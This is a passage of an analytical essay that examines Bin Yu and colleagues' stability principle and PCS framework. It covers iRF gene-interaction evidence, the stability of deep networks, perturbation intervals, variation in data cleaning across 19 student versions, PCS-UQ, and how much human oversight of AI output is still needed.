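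They do have two other kinds of evidence. In simulations with a known rule, iRF often recovered the whole rule, including one with eight features, while an ordinary forest rarely found more than two of a rule's features. In the fruit-fly test data, up to 60% of sequences were active when Krüppel, Giant and Zelda all bound strongly, compared with under 10% when Krüppel binding was below its median. That supports this three-way pattern, though not necessarily physical contact between the proteins.

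In the essay, Yu and Kumbier chose to cite a different figure, that earlier fruit-fly experiments had already reported 80% of the stable pairs (16 of 20). In the supplement, a pair counts as reported if one protein regulates the other, or if other researchers had linked their joint binding to higher activity in other genes. This broad definition covers more than the "physical interactions" in the paper's abstract.

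The larger problem is that the supplement doesn't say what share of the pairs iRF did not select were already known to interact. The study covered 23 such proteins, which form 253 pairs. If biologists had reported interactions for 30% of them, a random 20 would include about six known pairs, and 16 would be impressive. At 75%, a random 20 would include about 15, so 16 would be close to chance. The fruit-fly embryo is one of the most thoroughly studied systems in biology, so the rate could be fairly high, especially for the best-known proteins.

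All 20 pairs come from eight proteins, which can form only 28 pairs. iRF seems to have picked out eight important proteins and then reported most of the possible combinations. It would help to know how many of the other eight pairs were also in the literature. The 16 reported pairs that were in the literature aren't independent, since six involve Zelda and rest on the same one or two earlier papers. The 80% figure shows that iRF finds biologically sensible pairs, but it is weak evidence that stability separates real interactions from false ones.

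### A test in heart cells

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested iRF's predictions more directly in a study of heart disease, *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*. They looked for pairs of genes that together affect the thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. The team, which included Yu, Kumbier and Euan Ashley's laboratory at Stanford, used heart scans and genetic data from 29,661 people in the UK Biobank. They cut 15 million genetic variants down to 1,405, then trained a later version of iRF to distinguish people with heavy heart muscle from those with light heart muscle.

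The model was right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A signal this weak could easily lead to false discoveries, so the team kept only interactions that remained important under three different definitions of "heavy" and "light". Three pairs met this test, all involving a little-studied gene called CCDC141.

The team then tested two of the pairs in heart muscle cells grown from stem cells, using RNA to silence the genes. In healthy cells, silencing IGF1R reduced the median cell size by 6.6%, and silencing CCDC141 had no effect. Silencing both reduced it by 9.3%, more than the two separate effects combined, which supports an interaction. In cells with a mutation that causes heart disease, the reductions were 5.3% for IGF1R, 3.2% for CCDC141 and 8.5% for both. The joint effect here equals the sum of the separate ones, so the medians alone don't support an interaction in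 the diseased cells, although Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant departure from additivity in both kinds of cell.

The published version, *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (2025), keeps the conclusion that the genes interact non-additively. Yu's seminar slides, *Veridical Data Science towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), summarise the laboratory work as five sets of experiments, four of which found strong causal evidence. In *Behind the Science*, Kay's (2026) Stanford account of the project, Ashley said the only way to show causality was to "go into cells and actually manipulate those genes".

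This is much better evidence than the 80% figure, because the team made the predictions before testing them. But they didn't also silence a few pairs that the algorithm had rejected, which would have shown how often such effects turn up anyway. The genetic data came only from White British people, and Wang and colleagues couldn't repeat the analysis elsewhere because no other large study had both heart scans and genetic data. They also found no stable interactions among three or more genes, though finding such interactions had been iRF's main selling point in the fruit-fly work.

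### Are deep networks stable?

Yu and Kumbier write that deep learning is stable for measures based on prediction, but not for interpretability measures that rely on the fitted weights. They cite no evidence for either claim.

The half about weights is easy to defend, because networks with different weights can give exactly the same outputs. The unit from the first section has inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −1, so it passes on 0.8. If the next layer multiplies this by 3, the unit contributes 2.4. If we double the first two weights to 4 and −2 and halve the 3 to 1.5, the unit passes on 1.6 and still contributes 2.4. The two versions also contribute equal amounts for any other inputs. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the output unchanged.

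Some of the instability is therefore harmless and doesn't show that networks can't be interpreted. A method based on what a unit responds to, instead of the size of its weights, could give the same result for both versions of the network. Each method has to be tested separately to see whether its results also match across networks that began training from different random weights. Yu's 2024 slides include different random starting weights among the perturbations an analyst might try, and describe stability as a prerequisite for explainable AI.

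The claim about predictions is true only for some perturbations. When a hospital retrains its diagnostic software, overall accuracy may barely change even though individual patients receive different diagnoses. If two versions are each right about 90 of 100 patients but make their mistakes on different patients, they disagree about 20 of them. Sosa and Betancourt also cite studies in which accuracy fell on newly collected test data or when researchers deliberately changed the conditions.

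Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a network give the wrong answer, are a more dramatic exception. They were already well known when Yu and Kumbier wrote. A simplified calculation shows why testing with random noise can fail to find them. Suppose a program adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and someone changes every pixel by 0.01. If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01. If the person chooses every change to push the total in the same direction, it moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1, which is 100 times as much.

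Software could therefore pass the CT noise test and still be easy to fool. That may not matter much in a hospital where nobody wants to fool it, but it would matter to an insurer that pays claims based on scans. Yu's slides list adversarial attacks as another possible perturbation, so her later position is more demanding than the sentence in the essay.

### Stable but wrong

Sosa and Betancourt object that "stability alone cannot establish identification or scientific relevance". They accept that stability can show a conclusion doesn't depend on one particular way of analysing the data. But if the question can't be answered from the data, every reasonable analysis may give the same wrong answer.

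The useless stroke drug from the previous section is an example. It looked effective only because doctors gave it mostly to mild cases. Yet the result is very stable, because the drug would come out ahead in more than 99% of bootstrap samples drawn from all 200 patients.

In 2013 Yu called stability what reproducibility requires "at a minimum", and she has never claimed that it proves a result true. In *Building trust in medical AI algorithms with veridical data science*, an interview with Behr (2023), she says that stability analysis suggests hypotheses, and that proving causality requires laboratory experiments or clinical trials. On this view, researchers should distrust unstable results, and stable ones are worth testing properly.

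In the interview, she also makes the bolder claim that stability analysis can help remove many confounding factors. Whether it does so in the drug example depends entirely on the perturbation. Resampling the patients doesn't help, but analysing mild and severe cases separately does, because the drug then makes no difference in either group. To do this, the analyst has to suspect that severity matters and have data on it.

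## How did the paper lead to the PCS framework, and are people still needed?

A year after the essay, Yu and Kumbier released *Three principles of data science* (2019), a much longer paper on how people should analyse data. They proposed three requirements for any analysis: predictability, computability and stability, or PCS. The revised version, *Veridical data science* ("veridical" means truthful), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2020. The framework covers every stage of an analysis, from wording the question to acting on the answer.

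### From PQRS to PCS

The question of interest (Q) became "problem formulation". In 2018 the analyst had to pick the right quantity to calculate. In 2020 Yu and Kumbier added that a question often has several reasonable translations into data. A biologist who wants to know what regulates a gene could measure which proteins bind to the DNA near it, or how the gene's activity varies with the activity of those proteins across time and space. The biological conclusion should be roughly the same either way. The analyst therefore has to do more than under Q, where one good translation was enough.

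Population and representativeness became assumptions about data collection. Anyone who uses old data to guide a decision assumes that conditions will stay similar in the ways that matter. Yu and Kumbier connect this to external validity, the medical term for whether a study's results hold for people outside it, and point out that testing on data from new conditions, such as another city, addresses it directly. The older checklist was arguably clearer here because it posed representativeness as a question that a team had to answer, and an assumption is easy to leave unstated.

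Scrutiny came to have two parts, a reality check and a perturbation analysis. The usual reality check is prediction, so an analyst rejects or revises a model that predicts poorly on data that wasn't used to fit it. The perturbation analysis tests stability.

The biggest change in the 2020 article is that it also treats human input as a source of error. The essay had mostly treated it as something AI needs, provided somebody organises it. Analysts make many judgment calls that they never report, and Yu and Kumbier think this leads to more false discoveries. Other researchers have since found strong evidence that these choices affect results. In a September 2025 lecture, Yu cited a study in which 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about immigration and support for social policy using the same survey data. Their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones.

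Predictability and computability were new as named principles. Computability mainly means that the available computers can handle the analysis. A set of 1,000 proteins contains 499,500 pairs but about 41 billion groups of four, so a biologist can't simply test every group. The analyst has to narrow the search, and should record how and why. Computability also covers simulations, which let an analyst try a method on artificial data where the right answer is known.

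Yu applied her idea of stability to the modelling stage in a 2013 article, and the 2020 article extends it to the whole analysis. For example, clusters that a biologist sees in a chart should still appear with another sensible measure of distance. Other researchers had already proposed "multiverse analysis", which repeats an analysis on differently processed versions of a dataset. Yu and Kumbier acknowledge this and say they developed their principle independently.

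They also ask analysts to publish a notebook that combines code, charts and written reasons. Its six parts cover the problem, data collection and storage, cleaning, exploration, modelling, and interpretation. The 2019 version also had six parts, but it treated storage separately and had no part for exploration.

The name PQRS does not appear in the main text of the later PCS article, and the reference list leaves out the 2018 essay. The article does cite the 2013 article for stability, and a footnote likens the notebook's list to one in Yu's 2015 blog post on "data wisdom". The 2018 essay was therefore one step in a line of work that had started years earlier, and calling it the origin of PCS would be an exaggeration. Its clearest similarity to the later article is the concern with human decisions at every stage.

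However, in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) still name the PQRS checklist and cite the essay when they discuss how to choose examples for testing explanations of AI systems. They want the examples to represent the cases where people will ask for an explanation, which may be unusual or high-stakes.

### Perturbation intervals

The PCS framework's main tool is the perturbation interval, which shows how much a result changes when the analyst makes other reasonable choices. For example, if a hospital wants to predict how long a new stroke patient will stay, the interval would show how much the predicted stay changes under those choices.

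1. **Formulate.** The hospital decides to predict days in hospital. It will try linear regression, a random forest and a single decision tree. Some blood pressure readings are missing, so it will clean the data in two ways, once by dropping those patients and once by filling in the median. It will draw 100 bootstrap samples from each cleaned dataset.
2. **Screen.** It sets a maximum average error of three days on patients held back from training. The regression is off by 2.4 days and the forest by 2.1, but the tree is off by 4.0, so the hospital drops the tree.
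3. **Perturb.** Two algorithms, two cleaned datasets and 100 bootstrap samples give 400 predictions for the new patient.
4. **Report.** The hospital gives the 10th and 90th percentiles of the 400 predictions, along with its reasons for each choice.

Suppose the forest's predictions mostly fall between 9 and 11 days and the regression's between 6 and 8. The combined interval would run from about 6.3 to 10.7 days. If the hospital had tried only the forest, it would have reported 9 to 11 days and seemed much more certain than it should have.

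The interval describes how much the predictions disagree. It may not cover the actual stays of 80% of such patients, because two patients with identical records can still recover at different speeds. A hospital that wants to ensure 80% coverage has to check the intervals against real stays and widen them if necessary.

Yu and Kumbier propose a similar replacement for the usual hypothesis test. The analyst creates or selects data in which the supposed effect is absent, applies the same perturbations to them, and compares the two sets of results. In their fruit-fly case study, stretches of DNA that don't switch on genes provide the baseline. Yu and Kumbier distrust p-values as small as 10⁻⁸ because they depend on the extreme tail of a probability distribution, and there is rarely enough data to tell whether the tail has the assumed shape.

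### The simulations

Yu and Kumbier tested the method on the problem of finding the few relevant features among many irrelevant ones, which statisticians had already studied intensively. They started with 35 real measurements from fruit-fly DNA and added the product of every pair, which made 630 features. They then chose 25 of these at random and generated an artificial outcome by summing them and adding noise.

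They created six versions of this problem. Four used different kinds of noise, including noise with frequent extreme values and noise that varied in amount with the features. The other two broke the method's assumptions. In one, they removed 12 of the 25 real features before the analysis, and in the other, the outcome depended on whether both features in a pair passed a threshold.

For PCS, Yu and Kumbier kept the ten most accurate settings of the Lasso and fitted each to 100 bootstrap samples. A feature's score was the share of these 1,000 fits that selected it. They scored the features on each half of the data and averaged the results. The two competing methods give p-values instead. One applies standard large-sample theory, based on the normal distribution, to the features the Lasso selects. The other, selective inference, corrects for having used the same data to select the features and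 to test them.

In all six versions, PCS did better overall, finding more of the real features for a given rate of false ones. According to the 2019 version, its advantage was greatest when the other methods missed many real features. This happened when there were only 250 observations, when the noise varied with the features, and when the model was wrong.

These results are encouraging, but they make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Yu and Kumbier measure false positives as a share of the 605 irrelevant features. A method that found 15 real features and 30 false ones would have a false positive rate of only 5%, although two-thirds of its list would be wrong. The scores can help a biologist decide which features to test first in a laboratory, but not how many to test.

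The comparison also leaves out stability selection, an existing method that Yu and Kumbier note is similar to theirs but doesn't screen out models that predict badly. Without that method, the simulations can't show whether the screening, which is the new part, makes any difference.

### Who chooses the perturbations?

Yu and Kumbier acknowledge the most obvious objection, that the choice of perturbations is subjective. They reply that traditional statistics has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the probability model, and a confidence interval has little objective meaning if nobody has justified that choice. They want analysts to defend each perturbation in writing, so that reviewers and experts in the field can judge it.

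This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the traditional methods are free of judgment, but it's less convincing as a safeguard. The hospital could leave out the regression and report 9 to 11 days, or add five more versions of the forest, which would pull the combined interval towards the forest's predictions. It might give plausible reasons for either decision in its notebook. A reader would have to know the field well enough to notice what was missing, and would need the data and code to test it.

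Researchers often don't publish their code. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, praise a large American study of children's head injuries for its careful data collection and for making the data public. But its researchers published no code for cleaning or modelling, so outsiders can't easily evaluate the choices they made in those steps.

### Nineteen versions of one dataset

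Rewolinski and Yu used the head injury data to measure how much cleaning matters. The data came from a study of more than 43,000 children that aimed to identify those who could safely avoid a CT scan, since the radiation can cause cancer. In spring 2025, the 57 students in Yu's graduate class at Berkeley cleaned the data with the same instructions and advice from an emergency doctor, and 19 of them allowed Rewolinski and Yu to use their versions.

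The versions were very different. Some students dropped nearly a third of the children, and others kept less than a fifth of the features. When Rewolinski and Yu applied the same decision rule to all 19, the reported false negative rate ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%. The rate varied more between students than between bootstrap samples of any one student's data, partly because of a few outliers. An ordinary confidence interval would have left out the variation between students.

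The rates are puzzling. If they are shares of the seriously injured children, 0.05% means one missed child in 2,000. Rewolinski and Yu say that only about 5% of CT scans find injuries, so scanning every child would have found only about 2,150 injuries of any severity. The percentages may have a different denominator, or they may be proportions printed as percentages.

Also, the 19 versions probably weren't all reasonable. The students were on their first class project, and dropping a third of the patients may have been a mistake. Analysts using PCS are supposed to screen out poor analyses before measuring how much the rest disagree, but Rewolinski and Yu don't report doing so here. A useful check is an earlier exercise that Yu described in her lecture, in which three groups of students, each working with a doctor, cleaned brain injury data under the same guidelines. The uncertainty from cleaning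 was again about as large as the uncertainty from bootstrapping.

### Prediction intervals that reach their target

In *PCS-UQ*, Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) turned perturbation intervals into intervals meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time. They compared these with intervals from conformal prediction, a family of methods that sets an interval's width based on a model's errors on data it wasn't trained on. On 17 datasets, every method reached the 90% target. The PCS intervals were 10% to 20% shorter on average than those of two conformal methods, but only 5% shorter than those of the closest competitor, which also uses the bootstrap. That competitor had to use one algorithm for all 17 datasets, while PCS could choose a different one for each, which may explain part of the 5% difference.

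The more useful difference is that Agarwal and colleagues widen the intervals by multiplying them all by the same factor, instead of adding the same amount to each. Suppose a model's predictions for one patient vary by 1 day either way and for another by 4 days. Adding 2 days to both gives 3 and 6. Multiplying both by 1.8 gives 1.8 and 7.2, so more of the extra width goes to the patient whose predictions vary more. For house prices in Miami, adding a constant left the intervals for large houses too narrow, and multiplying corrected this.

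The finished method covers much less than the 2020 article proposed. It keeps only the most accurate algorithm, so it ignores disagreement between algorithms. None of the 17 datasets has missing values, and Agarwal and colleagues leave data cleaning and other judgment calls for future work. The 5% to 20% gains therefore don't show how well the method handles the kind of uncertainty that the 19 students produced.

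Computing time is another limit. For one set of images, training 100 versions of a neural network took 350 minutes, while the conformal methods took two. Agarwal and colleagues also tried two faster variants, which took three or four minutes because they train one network and make small random changes to it. Each method lists the labels that might be correct for an image, and shorter lists are more useful. The lists averaged 3.7 labels with 100 trained networks, 4.2 and 4.4 with the faster variants, and 6.5 with the best conformal method.

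### When the choices are out of sight

Large general-purpose models make all this harder. Alaa and Yu (2024), in *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models*, considered models that a company trains on huge amounts of text and images and that hospitals then adapt to their own tasks. The company makes many of the important judgment calls, such as which data to use and how to process them. The hospital usually can't see these choices, and it can't afford to retrain the model to find out whether they matter.

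Alaa and Yu recommended that companies document these choices and disclose basic facts about data and algorithms, much as drug and device makers do for the US Food and Drug Administration. They also recommended that hospitals report how much the output changes when they reword a prompt. They did not test either proposal with experiments. The second is much easier to carry out because a hospital can do it alone.

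Yu and Kumbier wrote in 2020 that PCS needed testing well beyond their own case studies, "especially by other researchers". In her lecture, Yu mentions extensions by others, such as those to spatial data and networks, but most of the successes she lists come from her group and its collaborators. One is a prostate cancer test that costs 55% less because it measures fewer genes. Rewolinski and Yu acknowledge that the successes are mainly in biology and medicine, where the group has close partners.

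### Are people still needed?

Yu and Kumbier predicted in 2018 that existing products would need less manual input and that demand for it would shift to new applications. They gave no dates or quantities, so it's hard to say what would have proved them wrong.

The part about new applications has held up well. Chatbots weren't among Yu and Kumbier's examples, but developers also train them on human writing and preferences, as Silver and Sutton describe. It's less clear whether the part about existing products has held up. Schmidt's account of the car industry suggests that its demand for labelled data didn't fall immediately. The amount needed for each car could also fall while the total grows, if enough companies build cars.

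People are also needed to check what AI produces. Sanchez and Yu write that AI output has grown much faster than the time experts have to review it, so nobody can check every case. They suggest concentrating on cases where the system was close to deciding the other way, or on high-risk groups. They would also let specialised AI systems do part of the auditing, once someone has tested them for safety. This is a change from Yu's position in 2018, when she gave the job of checking to people.

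Reviewing only borderline cases would be risky. Suppose software reads 10,000 scans a month and radiologists can recheck 200. If all 200 are borderline, the radiologists will never see a scan that the software misdiagnosed with high confidence. If they instead pick 50 of the 200 at random from the confident diagnoses, and 5% of all confident diagnoses are wrong, they have a 92% chance of rechecking at least one error.

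People aren't automatically good at this work. Sanchez and Yu cite cases of clinicians abandoning their own accurate judgment in favour of an AI tool's answer. The heart disease study by Wang, Tang and colleagues used a better arrangement, in which biologists reviewed gene interactions without knowing which ones iRF had ranked highly. The list included middle-ranked and random interactions, so the review tested the experts as well as the algorithm.

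AI can also take over some of the analysis. Rewolinski and Yu suggest using language models to write code for several cleaned versions of a dataset, to draft documentation and to produce altered charts for blind comparisons. They tell analysts to check everything and not to let the models draw conclusions from charts. Rewolinski and Yu didn't compare a model's conclusions with an analyst's, so this is advice rather than a finding about what the models can do. They also caution that their specific recommendations might not hold in a few years.

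If AI makes the cleaning much less work, a team could try hundreds of versions instead of 19, which would remove one of the main practical obstacles to PCS. But if the same model produced all the versions, they might share its tendencies and agree more than versions from independent analysts would. The team would still need to include some versions from people or from unrelated models.

The forecast that "humans and statistics" would both remain indispensable is more likely to hold for statistics than for humans, because an AI system that cleans data, holds some back for testing and measures how much its results vary is doing statistics even if no statistician is involved.

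The case for people is strongest where a choice depends on values. In one of their tests, Rewolinski and Yu recommended a CT scan whenever a child's estimated risk of a serious brain injury was above 1 in 313, their figure for the lifetime risk of cancer from the scan. This treats a missed brain injury and a later cancer as equally bad. If parents and doctors think the missed injury is ten times worse, the threshold should be 1 in 3,130, and many more children should have scans. An AI system could calculate either threshold, but it couldn't determine from the head injury data how much worse one harm is than the other.
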